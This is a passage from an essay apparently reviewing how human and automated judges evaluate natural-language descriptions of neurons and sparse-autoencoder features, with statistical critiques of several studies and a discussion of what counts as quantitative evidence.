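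The researchers used two-sample t-tests to compare Linear Explanations with each competing method. Its lead over INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA was significant at the 5% level in both networks and with both kinds of prior. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect was significant with SigLIP's priors (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and 0.004 for ViT-B-16) but not with votes alone (p = 0.06 and 0.43). The exact p-values need some caution, because the paper reports 0.008 for INVERT on ResNet-50 with votes alone, but a calculation from its rounded means and standard errors gives about 0.03. A paired test would have suited the data better.

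The scoring may favour Linear Explanations. The version of the method in the study uses a SigLIP model to find concepts that match a neuron's activations, and the scoring uses a closely related model to help decide which images show those concepts. If both models misclassify wolves as huskies, the description "husky" gets credit for a neuron that responds to wolves. Replacing SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP 2, gave similar results, but the two may share many errors because they are closely related. The votes alone are safer evidence, but they leave the order of the top two methods uncertain.

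The study also tested most of the descriptions on the same images used to generate them, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* advises against. The effect is probably small, because a single phrase can hardly overfit 50,000 photographs. Reusing the images could still favour methods that search a long list of concepts for the best match.

All the scores are low. Workers' mistakes explain part of this, but even an automated evaluation gave Linear Explanations only 0.24 on ResNet-50. That score rose to 0.38 when the method could use four or five concepts per neuron, which suggests that single phrases are too simple for many of these neurons. One neuron in the same layer responded to both trains and invertebrates. But in ViT-B-16, a few descriptions scored above 0.5, including one for a neuron that seems to respond only to Alpine ibex and mountain goats.

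### Why Describe-and-Dissect lost its lead

On the 1-to-5 ratings, Describe-and-Dissect was about half a point ahead of CLIP-Dissect in both networks. In the new study, CLIP-Dissect is ahead, averaging 0.146 across the two networks with SigLIP's priors, compared with 0.104 for Describe-and-Dissect. One possible explanation is that raters of top images had been rewarding the wrong thing.

That conclusion is only partly justified. With votes alone, the two methods score almost the same on ResNet-50, at 0.101 and 0.102, and a majority vote gives both 0.098. On ViT-B-16, CLIP-Dissect's lead from votes alone is about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With SigLIP's priors, its lead is 1.7 standard errors on ResNet-50 and 2.9 on ViT-B-16. These standard errors assume that the two methods' scores are uncorrelated across neurons. The workers' answers are enough to show that Describe-and-Dissect's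 large lead has disappeared, but not that it is behind without SigLIP's priors.

Oikarinen and colleagues blame its uneven quality and its focus on top-activating images, which they think leads to overly specific descriptions. A phrase such as "animals resting on grass" might fit all ten images a rater sees but few of the thousands of others that activate the neuron. It would then get a high rating and a low correlation, as with "poodle".

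However, besides the metric, the images, most of the layers and the language model that summarised the captions differed from those in Bai and colleagues' study, and one of the two networks was now a transformer.

Describe-and-Dissect's longer descriptions could also lower its correlations relative to CLIP-Dissect's, even if both methods' descriptions were equally accurate. A rater can give a mostly correct phrase a 4, but a worker who sees an animal standing on grass has to answer yes or no to "animals resting on grass." Longer phrases also tend to describe rarer things, so workers' mistakes reduce the correlations for those phrases more.

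One could separate these explanations by having people rate the exact descriptions used in the new study, for the same neurons, from 1 to 5. If Describe-and-Dissect still received the highest ratings, the differences in layers, models and language model could not explain the reversal.

Some evidence does come from another direction. The researchers used each method's descriptions to find ResNet-50 neurons that could recognise classes the network had not trained on. For every class, they picked the neuron whose description was closest in meaning to the class name and measured how well its activation separated that class from the others. The average AUCs were:

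| Classes | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.751 | 0.697 |
| CIFAR100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.723 |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.692 |

In each row, Linear Explanations ranks first and CLIP-Dissect beats Describe-and-Dissect. This order fits the correlations better than the ratings. Most of the gaps are small, and class names may suit CLIP-Dissect's one-word descriptions. But the test measures what someone can do with a description, without relying on anyone's opinion of it.

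### Predicting activations instead of giving an opinion

A low correlation is as ambiguous as a low fit rating. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that scoring a feature through a one-sentence explanation makes it hard to separate the quality of the explanation from how interpretable the feature is.

Forced-choice experiments can test understanding without a written description. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed participants reference images for one channel of an image network. They then showed them two new photographs, only one of which activated the channel strongly, and asked them to pick that one. Someone who understands the channel should choose correctly, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

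Participants who saw synthetic reference images, optimised by computer to activate the channel, were right 82% of the time (± 4). Those who saw ordinary photographs that strongly activated it were right 92% of the time (± 2). With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Participants' opinions varied on how interpretable the synthetic images were, so a study that had only asked for opinions could have missed the clear difference in accuracy.

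Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same kind of task on a much larger scale in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 120,000 responses about roughly 760 units from nine networks. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to predict, and none of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet, from 2014. Every choice in the task has a correct answer, so percentages can be compared across networks, which isn't guaranteed for mean ratings.

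A forced choice between extremes can also fail to detect an explanation that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the 2023 task as approximately a measure of AUC, a metric that fails their tests. A participant might wrongly think that the dog neuron responds to all animals, and have to choose between a photograph of a dog and a random image without one. Two thirds of the time, the random image shows no animal and she chooses correctly. In the remaining third, both images show animals and she has to guess. She will be right 83% of the time, although three quarters of the images she expects to activate the neuron don't.

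Harder pairs would reveal the mistake. Someone who thinks the neuron responds to animals couldn't choose between a dog and a cat, so her accuracy would fall to 50%. The annotators in *SAEExplainer* made this kind of choice between two similar texts. But the researcher has to find suitable pairs, and the difficulty of the task depends on how she finds them.

### When top-activating inputs are enough

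Rating top images is much cheaper than any of these alternatives. Three workers can rate a description for 15 cents in wages, while the tasks in *Beyond Top Activations* cost $1.80 per description even after all the savings. A researcher with a fixed budget could therefore rate 12 times as many neurons, without importance sampling or assumptions about error rates.

Ratings of top-activating inputs are good at catching wrong descriptions. If "music" fits none of the 10 images out of 50,000 that activate a neuron most, a rater can reject it without checking the rest. Fitting most of the top images is close to a minimum requirement for a description of what activates a neuron most, so a low rating is more informative than a high one, provided the neuron has a clear meaning.

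A high rating is most informative when a feature has a single meaning throughout its activation range. The images that activate it most strongly then resemble those that activate it more weakly, and a description that fits the first ten probably fits the next thousand. Oikarinen and colleagues think that methods such as Describe-and-Dissect might do better on sparse autoencoder features for this reason. Their study covered only ordinary neurons, many of which have several meanings, so its results may understate how well these methods describe features.

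Even when a neuron has only one meaning, a description that is too broad can get full marks, as "animal" does for the dog neuron. The easiest remedy is to add a few images that fit the description but barely activate the neuron, which a model such as SigLIP could find. For "animal", the search would turn up cats and horses. A rater who sees ten dogs marked "active" and ten other animals marked "inactive" would have good reason to choose "disagree".

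## Small human panels as a check on automated scores

People cannot rate every feature of a large sparse autoencoder. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimates that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier automatic methods. Collecting three crowd ratings of each description, at five cents per rating, would add $225,000. Researchers therefore have a language model score the descriptions as well as write them, and ask a few people to score a small sample. If the two sets of scores are similar, the researchers rely on the model's scores for the rest. The human ratings are then evidence about the scoring model, and only indirectly about the features.

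### Human writers and human judges in 2023

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023) uses GPT-4 to describe a neuron. A model called the simulator then uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Like a low fit rating, a low score can result from a poor description or from a neuron that is hard to describe. It can also result from a simulator that predicts poorly even when the description is good.

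Human comparisons help to separate these causes. Bills et al. hired contractors both to write descriptions and to evaluate them. OpenAI, which published the work, reports that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's, so the descriptions were partly at fault. The simulator was also imperfect. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports that larger simulators did better but had not reached human performance. It gives an average score of only 0.147 for the neurons in one layer.

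These comparisons with people revealed shortcomings in the automatic method, and a follow-up paper, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found more. It tested whether GPT-2 XL's neurons activate on all the texts that refer to the concept in GPT-4's description, and only on those. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal role in how the model handled the concept.

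Newer studies use stronger models as judges, and their human comparisons usually serve to show that the judge is good enough.

### Matching percentages without matching features

*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced RouteSAE, an autoencoder that draws on several layers of a language model instead of one. GPT-4o read the contexts in which a feature was active and labelled it low-level (such as the word "Olympics"), high-level (such as the pattern "more X than Y") or undiscernible. It also rated the feature's interpretability from 1 to 5. To check GPT-4o's judgments, people judged 100 RouteSAE features from the same contexts, using the same scoring prompt.

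People and GPT-4o put nearly identical percentages of features in each category, which Shi and colleagues take as strong agreement. But the percentages could be identical even if the two disagreed about every feature. If each labeled 50 features low-level, 40 high-level and 10 undiscernible, GPT-4o could have given "low-level" to exactly the 50 features that people put in the other two categories.

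On most features, the ratings differed by less than two points, which means at most one point when ratings are whole numbers. Two judges who picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random would agree this closely 52% of the time. Chance agreement is even more likely when most ratings are high, and GPT-4o's averages for RouteSAE were above 4.4. If two unrelated judges each gave 50% 5s, 40% 4s and 10% 3s, they would be within a point of each other on 90% of features.

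The main use of GPT-4o's ratings was to compare autoencoder designs. RouteSAE's average rating was 22.3% higher than the baseline's at the same sparsity, a gap of about 0.8 points. Random differences between GPT-4o's ratings and people's would largely cancel in averages over 100 features, and overrating every design by the same amount wouldn't change the gap. But the gap would be misleading if GPT-4o overrated one design more than another, and a check that covers only RouteSAE features can't detect this. A check of 50 features from RouteSAE and 50 from a rival would have taken the same amount of work.

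### How 97.3% agreement can give a correlation of 0.74

In *C2R*, the judge makes predictions instead of giving ratings. A language model describes a feature from 15 passages, and GPT-5-mini uses the description to predict which of 15 new passages activate the feature. The feature's score is the share of correct predictions. Three annotators recruited from a university did both steps for 30 features, each writing their own descriptions and making 450 predictions.

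| | Predictions matching GPT-5-mini | Mismatches out of 450 | Correlation between feature scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 97.8% | 10 | 0.74 |
| Annotator 2 | 96.7% | 15 | 0.63 |
| Annotator 3 | 97.6% | 11 | 0.86 |
| Average | 97.3% | 12 | 0.74 |

The match rate compares predictions about single passages, while the correlation compares scores for whole features. When an annotator and GPT-5-mini disagree about a passage, exactly one of them is right, which moves their scores for that feature apart by one passage out of 15. Twelve mismatches are few among 450 predictions, but they affect the correlation more if the features' scores are close together.

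Let V be the variance of the scores across features, counted in passages, and d the average squared difference between the two judges' scores for the same feature. If both judges have the same average and variance, then

r = 1 − d / (2V).

If the 12 mismatches fall on 12 different features, d is 12/30, or 0.4. Features in this study average about 14 correct predictions out of 15, which leaves little room for variation. With a standard deviation of 0.9 passages, V is 0.81 and the correlation is 0.75. With a standard deviation of 3 passages and the same 12 mismatches, the correlation would be 0.98.

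Mismatches within a feature can also cancel out if the annotator is right about one passage and GPT-5-mini is right about another. This may explain why the third annotator has a higher correlation than the first despite having one more mismatch.

The match rate is still impressive, because two judges who were each right 92% of the time but made their mistakes independently would agree on only 85% of passages. If the 30 features were typical, GPT-5-mini made about 36 mistakes in its 450 predictions. There were only 12 mismatches, so an annotator must have made at least 24 of the same mistakes. GPT-5-mini therefore seems to interpret these features much as a person does, including those that are hard to work out from 15 passages.

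The correlation is more relevant to which features are interpretable, but 30 features are too few to estimate it precisely. The 95% interval around 0.74 runs from about 0.52 to 0.87.

Neither figure shows that GPT-5-mini can rank similar autoencoders. In one comparison, the new design scored 0.924 and the Batch TopK design it builds on scored 0.921. Replacing GPT-5-mini with a person could shift either average by up to 0.027, nine times the gap. Repeating the scoring with GPT-5 left the order of all five designs unchanged, but two models from the same company may share errors. (The paper's abstract says that the new design enhances interpretability, but its discussion of these scores says only that the design has no significant effect on it. Over five training runs, the two averages were 0.9309 and 0.9311.)

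### Forty features and a pass mark

*From Input to Output*, from September 2026, describes an agent that works out what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. A language model rates the agent's explanation of the connection from 1 to 5. If the rating is below 4, or if the descriptions of the input or output fail their own tests, the agent can revise its work for up to ten rounds.

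Repeated revision might tailor explanations to the automated judge's quirks without improving them, so a human check has to cover the final versions. In this check, two researchers rated 40 of the final explanations without seeing the judge's ratings or each other's.

| | Same pass decision | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and researcher 1 | 38 of 40 | 0.809 |
| Judge and researcher 2 | 37 of 40 | 0.777 |
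| Researcher 1 and researcher 2 | 37 of 40 | 0.865 |

The last row is a useful benchmark because a judge is unlikely to agree with people much more than they agree with each other. The judge did as well as a second researcher on pass decisions and slightly worse on the order of the ratings.

With only 40 features, these results are imprecise. The 95% interval for 38 matches out of 40 runs from 83% to 99%, so the judge could disagree with the first researcher on anywhere from 1% to 17% of features. For 37 out of 40, the interval runs from 80% to 98%.

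Some matches are also due to chance. Two unrelated judges who each pass a share p of features agree on p² + (1 − p)² of them.

| Share that each judge passes | Agreement by chance | Expected matches out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20 |
| 70% | 58% | 23 |
| 80% | 68% | 27 |
| 90% | 82% | 33 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 36 |

Chance alone would produce about 23 matches, compared with the 38 observed. This estimate comes from the researchers' own agreement, 92.5% with a kappa of 0.826, which implies a chance agreement of about 57%. If 95% of the features had passed, chance would have produced about 36 matches. The sample deliberately included features with low, middle and high ratings. A random sample would have made a high match rate easier to reach by chance, because at least 80% of the full set of 250 features passed.

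Choosing features this way can inflate agreement, because clear failures are easier to agree on than borderline cases. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the accounts from the full set and made the same pass decision as the original judge only 80.4% of the time. If each model passed 80% of the accounts, that is a kappa of about 0.39. GPT-5.6 Sol may be a worse judge than the two researchers, or the 40 features may have been easier to judge than the rest. Human ratings of a random sample would help tell which.

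### What the cut at 4 leaves out

Turning a five-point rating into a pass or fail counts a 1 and a 3 as agreement, although they are two points apart, and a 3 and a 4 as disagreement. It also hides some biases. If the judge gave a 5 wherever people gave a 4, every pass decision would still match. A rank correlation might not reveal the problem, since a judge can be too generous and still rank the features correctly. But the judge's average would be too high, and the paper reports averages, which rose from 3.0 to 4.0 as the agent revised its accounts.

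The pass/fail cut in this study also avoids a problem with the order of the rubric's lowest scores. An explanation scores 1 if no relation between input and output is supported and 2 if the evidence contradicts the proposed relation, but a contradicted explanation isn't obviously better than an unsupported one. Both scores fail, so their order doesn't affect the pass decisions, though it does affect the correlations.

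A five-by-five table of the judge's ratings against a person's would show all of this, including whether disagreements cluster around the pass mark. It would also show how many of the judge's passes people reject, which matters most to anyone relying on the features that pass. If 27 of the 40 features passed and people rejected two of those 27, the rejection rate would be 7%, but the interval would reach about 24%.

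### When people are more accurate than the model

Oikarinen and colleagues could check human and automatic evaluation against an outside standard because their validation test took the true correlation between description and activation from ImageNet's labels.

They compared crowd workers' votes, the image–text model SigLIP, and a combination of the two. The best choice depended on how many human judgements they could afford for each neuron, where one judgement is one worker's answer about one image.

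| Human judgements per neuron | Cost at $0.004 each | Most accurate evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | Less than $0.40 | SigLIP alone |
| 100 to 1,000 | $0.40 to $4 | Votes combined with SigLIP |
| More than 1,000 | More than $4 | Votes alone |

SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human judgements. It can label every image in the dataset, so it has no sampling error, but labelling more images doesn't remove its errors about a concept. The error of a human evaluation shrinks as more workers label more images, so a small human study is mostly noise, but a large enough one becomes more accurate than SigLIP.

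The main crowd study used 540 judgements per neuron (180 images with three workers each), which falls in the middle range. By this test, its results from votes alone were less accurate than SigLIP alone would have been. Votes are still a useful but noisy check on whether SigLIP's scores are biased towards a particular method.

The cut-offs of 100 and 1,000 come from only ten neurons, with short class names that suit SigLIP. In a larger test, SigLIP was close to chance at recognising the concepts of about 11% of neurons, and people would probably outperform it much sooner on those. The cut-offs are also for yes-or-no labels on images, so they can't be applied to ratings from 1 to 5.

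### Is the check circular?

Researchers use a language model to score explanations partly because human ratings are noisy and scarce, but then check the model's accuracy against a few human ratings. If the panel is unreliable, it seems odd to treat it as the standard, because a disagreement could come from an error in either the model's score or the person's rating.

Random noise in the human ratings tends to lower their correlation with an automated judge's scores. If a person's ratings have reliability ρ, even a perfect judge can't be expected to correlate with them at more than √ρ. That limit is about 0.52 for a crowd worker in the ResNet-50 study, where kappa was 0.274. For the researchers who rated the 40 features, it is about 0.93, taking their correlation of 0.865 as the reliability. The judge's average correlation with them was 0.79, which suggests a correlation of about 0.85 with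 noise-free ratings. A good judge can therefore correlate poorly with a noisy panel, but noise alone is unlikely to give a bad judge a high correlation unless the sample is very small.

GPT-4o can agree with the people who checked it and still be a bad judge if they share a bias. Both were given the same contexts and scoring prompt, so both would miss whatever the contexts leave out. This kind of check shows only that the model can stand in for a person doing the same task.

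The circularity largely disappears when something other than the panel's opinion decides who is right. In *C2R*, the feature's actual activations decide whether a prediction is correct, for people and for GPT-5-mini alike. *From Input to Output* tests its descriptions of inputs in a similar way. A language model writes some prompts that fit the description and some near misses that don't, and the researchers run them all through the network. With a as the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature and b as the share of near misses that leave it inactive, the score is

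2ab / (a + b).

A description passes only if it scores at least 0.8 on both. People could still usefully check whether the prompts fit the description, which is much simpler than judging whether the description fits the feature.

### Correcting the judge instead of approving it

A small human panel can correct a model's average rating even when there is no independent correct answer to compare it with. A researcher averages the model's ratings over thousands of features, then subtracts the average difference between the model's and people's ratings in a random sample of those features. If the model rates the sample half a point higher than people do on average, the researcher lowers the overall average by half a point.

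Suppose the model's and people's ratings have the same standard deviation, σ, and correlate at r. With n features in the sample, the standard error of the corrected average is about

σ × √[2(1 − r) / n].

With σ = 1, r = 0.8 and n = 100, this standard error is 0.063, compared with 0.10 for the human ratings alone. The estimate is as precise as one from 250 human ratings without the model. At r = 0.5 the model doesn't improve the estimate, and below that this simple correction is worse than ignoring the model. The correlation is more useful to report than the match rate because it determines how much human work the model saves.

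To compare two autoencoders, the researcher needs a separate sample and correction for each, because the model may inflate scores more for one than for the other. With 100 features from each and r = 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.09 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.8 points but not one of 0.1.

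## Whether ratings count as quantitative evidence

Human ratings of neuron descriptions come with means, margins of error and p-values, but some researchers who publish such ratings call them qualitative, and others reserve "quantitative" for tests that involve no raters. These researchers use "quantitative" for different properties of evidence, and a rating study can have some of these properties without the others.

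### How researchers use the word

In the main part of their CLIP-Dissect paper, Oikarinen and Weng separate qualitative results, which are example descriptions next to images, from quantitative ones, which come from the output layer. On one measure of how similar the descriptions are to the correct class names, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.53, Network Dissection 0.30 and MILAN 0.28. They list as one advantage of this test that it "avoids the need for human evaluation".

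In the appendix, however, they call their crowd study "a more objective quantitative measure" of the same thing. They describe the ratings from their earlier study as subjective, although two evaluators produced those numerical ratings by much the same procedure.

At a reviewer's suggestion, they also tested whether descriptions of hidden neurons could be used to guess what an image shows. For each image, they found the neuron in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the network's answer, then guessed the class whose name was closest in meaning to that neuron's description. The guess was right for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's descriptions, 3.4% with Network Dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. They like this test because it is automated and uses more than a few top images.

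Bai and colleagues report their qualitative evaluation, quantitative evaluation and crowd study in separate sections. The quantitative section again covers output neurons. But when they write in the abstract that "qualitative and quantitative analysis" shows their method to be better, the evidence they give comes from the crowd study, where people were more than twice as likely to select the method's descriptions as best.

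Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduce their blinded ratings as a way to gain "a more qualitative understanding" of Gated SAE features. By "qualitative" they seem to mean that a person looked at individual features, rather than measuring automatically how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations. They still analyse the ratings with more statistics than almost anyone else in this field. Besides the signed-rank tests, they checked whether features of the two language models received different ratings overall (p = 0.84) and whether the advantage of Gated features differed between the models (p = 0.95).

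Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, say that free-text descriptions of neurons have no "universally accepted quantitative evaluation measure". They know of earlier human studies, including one in which crowd workers picked the best explanation of each feature, but they say the field lacks a single procedure that anyone can apply to any vision network and any description method.

### Four senses of "quantitative"

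These uses of the word are easier to compare if one separates four senses:

- In the statistical sense, evidence is quantitative if researchers report it as numbers and estimate how far chance could explain them.
- In the measurement sense, the numbers must stand for an attribute that itself has quantitative structure, as length does.
- In the observer-independent sense, the result must not depend on who carries out the procedure.
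- In the refutable sense, the result must have been able to show that a claim stated in advance was false.

A claim can be refutable without containing a number, as with a forecast that it will rain tomorrow. A number can also depend on who produces it. If a visitor counts the paintings in a museum that they find beautiful, another visitor would get a different count.

Rating studies nearly always qualify in the statistical sense. The other three senses are where people disagree.

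### Michell on measurement

The psychologist Joel Michell defended the measurement sense in *Quantitative Science and the Definition of Measurement in Psychology* (1997). On his account, to measure an attribute is to estimate the ratio of its magnitude to a unit of the same attribute. A table is 1.8 metres long because its length is 1.8 times the length of a metre. Such ratios exist only if the levels of the attribute are ordered and add up as lengths do.

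Michell argued that whether an attribute has this structure is an empirical question, which researchers should answer before they claim that an instrument measures it. He accused psychologists of skipping the question, which was easy to do under Stevens's broad definition of measurement. Stevens would count giving "stripes" a 4 and "zebra" a 2 as measurement as long as the rater follows a consistent rule, but Michell would not unless someone had shown that fit comes in amounts that add up.

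Nobody can lay two descriptions end to end like rulers, but there is an indirect way to look for additive structure. In *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964), Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that it can leave traces in the order of the answers alone. Suppose that how well a description seems to fit depends on how many of the ten images it matches (a) and how specific it is (x). A researcher prepares descriptions at three levels of each and asks raters only which of two combinations fits better. If the two influences add up, so that fit = f(a) + g(x), the answers must obey this rule:

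if (a₁, x₂) ≥ (a₂, x₁) and (a₂, x₃) ≥ (a₃, x₂), then (a₁, x₃) ≥ (a₃, x₁).

To see why, write each "if" condition as an inequality between sums:

f(a₁) + g(x₂) ≥ f(a₂) + g(x₁)

f(a₂) + g(x₃) ≥ f(a₃) + g(x₂)

Adding them and cancelling f(a₂) and g(x₂), which appear on both sides, leaves f(a₁) + g(x₃) ≥ f(a₃) + g(x₁).

If raters consistently break the rule, no way of assigning numbers to the answers will make these two influences additive. If they follow it, the case for additive structure gets stronger, although a few noisy comparisons would prove little. None of the neuron rating studies described so far included such a test, so it is unknown whether fit is a quantity in Michell's sense.

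### Results that could refute a claim

The refutable sense comes mainly from Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They worry that interpretability researchers build intuitions from striking examples without stating hypotheses that could turn out to be false. In one of their examples, a neuron responds to random noise, but a procedure that searches for its ideal image may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static that activates the neuron most.

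Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Researchers found that resetting all of a network's parameters left many of these maps nearly unchanged. The maps had seemed convincing partly because they pick out edges, which people also notice.

Leavitt and Morcos say that a lack of quantification holds research back, because relying on pictures makes it easy for researchers to cherry-pick examples and see what they hope to see. But they also complain that too few researchers run controlled experiments with human subjects, so they shouldn't be cited against human ratings in general. Their objection applies to a rating study if no possible result would have counted against its claim.

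The Gated SAE study does fairly well by this standard. The team had designed the new autoencoder and ran a one-sided test of whether people found its features more interpretable, but the result was not clear enough to conclude that they did. The CLIP-Dissect crowd study also included a comparison that could have undermined the paper's claim, because people rated random words as well as the real descriptions. If the random words had averaged 3.5, the real descriptions' average of 3.57 would have been worthless as evidence.

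Many rating studies could come closer to the standard at no cost if researchers wrote down, before collecting any answers, which methods they would compare, how large a difference would matter, which neurons and workers they would exclude, and how they would analyse the rest. Otherwise, they can make those choices after seeing which ones favour their method.

Researchers can also refute a description without asking anyone for a rating. Kissane and colleagues studied a feature in a small language model that seemed to detect a particular kind of repetition. After a text has contained "blackboard", for example, the feature activates when "black" appears again, and it makes the model more likely to continue with "board". They wrote a program to find every token that fit this pattern and compared its results with the feature's activations. The two matched well at high activations and less well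 at low ones. In a million tokens, the program found 68 that fit the pattern but did not activate the feature.

They also tested two rival descriptions. If the feature responded to repetition in general, it should have activated throughout a repeated random sequence of tokens, but it activated only where "board" came next. If it responded whenever the model expected "board", it should have activated after "ran her fingernails on a chalk", but it didn't.

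This is a much harder test than asking someone whether 20 passages share a pattern. Kissane and colleagues read the 68 exceptions by hand and judged that "board" was not a sensible continuation in any of them, and they attributed the poor match at low activations to mundane causes. They may well be right, but the test is much less likely to refute a description if its author can explain away the exceptions afterwards. A stricter test would build that explanation into the program and run it on new text.

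*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies Leavitt and Morcos's standard to the use of interpretability for debugging models. It requires a stable causal unit, predictable effects from intervening on that unit, and clear criteria for success or failure. A fit rating can't provide evidence of the first two, because a rating study involves no interventions.

### The argument from order

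One argument against treating ratings as quantitative evidence follows Michell:

1. Evidence about an attribute is quantitative only if it measures an attribute with quantitative structure.
2. A rating records only that someone placed a description in a higher or lower category.
3. Nobody has shown that the categories correspond to amounts of a quantity.
4. So an average of ratings is not quantitative evidence about how well descriptions fit.

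The second and third premises are hard to deny. The usual reply is to reject the first, on the grounds that counts and orderings are enough for statistical inference. Suppose that raters prefer a new method's description for 70 of 100 neurons. If the two methods were equally likely to win on each neuron, a result at least that good would occur about once in 25,000 studies. This calculation requires no assumption about the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree". The count of 70 is also a quantity even by Michell's standard, because 70 neurons are twice as many as 35.

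The vote count measures how often raters prefer the new descriptions, but not how much better those descriptions are. Bai and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that their descriptions are "up to 2-4× better" than those of other methods. That range roughly matches the votes. On ResNet-50, workers selected Describe-and-Dissect as best 4.0 times as often as Network Dissection and 2.2 times as often as CLIP-Dissect. But its mean rating was only 1.3 times Network Dissection's, and if the five answers had been numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the ratio would have been 1.5. None of these ratios measures how many times better the descriptions are, and there may be no such number.

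The argument therefore undermines claims about the size of an improvement, but not claims about which method people prefer. Mean ratings can support a ranking of methods when the order stays the same after the scale is recoded.

### The argument from subjectivity

Another argument concerns the raters:

1. Quantitative evidence does not depend on who collects it.
2. Ratings depend on who gives them.
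3. So ratings are not quantitative evidence.

Some researchers who run rating studies seem to accept at least the second premise. Kissane and colleagues write that their method "heavily relies on subjective human judgement", and Oikarinen and Weng say something similar about their two evaluators.

The reply is that "subjective" has two meanings. It can mean that a result is about what goes on in people's minds, or that it changes with the person asked. Whether drivers can read a road sign from 100 metres is a fact about drivers, and the only way to find out is to test some of them. Similarly, whether a description makes sense to people is a fact about people. If a second group of raters gives much the same answers as the first, the result doesn't depend on which group was asked, even though it is about opinions. Each study therefore needs to check the second premise with a measure of agreement.

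Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, go further and make people part of the definition. For them, interpretability is the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a human. They sort ways of evaluating explanations into three types:

| Type of evaluation | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing a real task | Doctors diagnosing patients with a model's help |
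| Human-grounded | People doing a simplified task | Volunteers choosing the better of two explanations |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A formal proxy, such as how sparse a model is |

Ratings of neuron descriptions are human-grounded evaluations. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three human-grounded experiments. In a binary forced choice, people pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they use an explanation to predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output.

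They describe the forced choice as a "basic face-validity test made quantitative". Face validity means that something looks right to the people judging it. On this view, counting people's choices makes the test quantitative, but it still tests only whether explanations look right. The vote for the best description in Bai and colleagues' study is the same test with four options, and fit ratings are the same kind of evidence. Tasks in which people predict a neuron's activations are a form of forward simulation, so they also show whether an explanation is useful.

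Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend evaluation without people mainly for classes of models that human experiments have already validated. Feldhus and Kopf similarly argue that human judgement is essential for checking automated metrics, because people will read the descriptions. Both views fit poorly with calling the automatic test "quantitative" and treating the human study as a supplement.

It also matters whether the raters resemble the people who will use the explanations. Feldhus and Kopf suggest that human evaluation is uncommon in this field partly because researchers have mostly wanted explanations for experts who debug models. If only experts will use a feature's description, ratings from two experts may be more relevant than ratings from a thousand non-experts.

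The reply has limits, because people can feel that they understand something when they don't. In an experiment that Leavitt and Morcos cite, people who saw saliency maps were no better at predicting a model's answers than people who hadn't seen them. A researcher who claims that people understand a description should therefore have them use it. Even close agreement among people can't establish whether a description is accurate, because its accuracy depends on the neuron.

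### The argument from top-activating images

A third argument starts from that dependence on the neuron:

1. Evidence about a neuron must depend on what the neuron does.
2. Raters see only the inputs that activate the neuron most, and on those inputs a description that is far too broad or too narrow can look perfect.
3. So a high rating is not quantitative evidence that a description is accurate.

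Kopf and colleagues make much the same point as the second premise about earlier human studies.

One can accept both premises and still object to the word "quantitative" in the conclusion. The ratings may not reflect what researchers want to know, but that is a problem of validity, and a measurement can be quantitative without being valid for a given purpose. For example, a kitchen scale gives a jar's weight in grams, which is poor evidence of its height.

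Kopf and colleagues' own alternative shows that validity and quantity can come apart in an automated test too. Their procedure has three steps:

1. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the description.
2. The researcher runs these pictures through the network, along with a control set of ordinary photographs, and records the neuron's activations.
3. The score shows how clearly the neuron's activations separate the generated pictures from the controls. One version is the AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none.

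When the procedure was tested on output neurons of four networks, the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The scores easily separated correct descriptions from unrelated ones without relying on human opinions.

But the procedure, like ratings, doesn't detect when an explanation is too narrow. For the neuron that activates on all dogs, "poodle" would score close to 1, because the generated pictures would all show poodles. The score also depends on the image generator and the wording of its prompt, which partly replace the raters in a human study. When Kopf and colleagues compared five prompts, the poorly constructed one produced the pictures least like real photographs.

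If a study presents mean ratings as quantitative evidence that descriptions are accurate, but the ratings hardly depend on accuracy beyond the top ten images, the claim is poorly supported, even if we call the problem one of validity. This objection is the hardest of the three for a rating study to answer. More raters reduce noise, and ordinal models avoid the assumption of equal steps, but neither provides information about how the neuron responds to images that no rater saw.

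### Four hard cases

The senses give different verdicts on studies that all report numbers.

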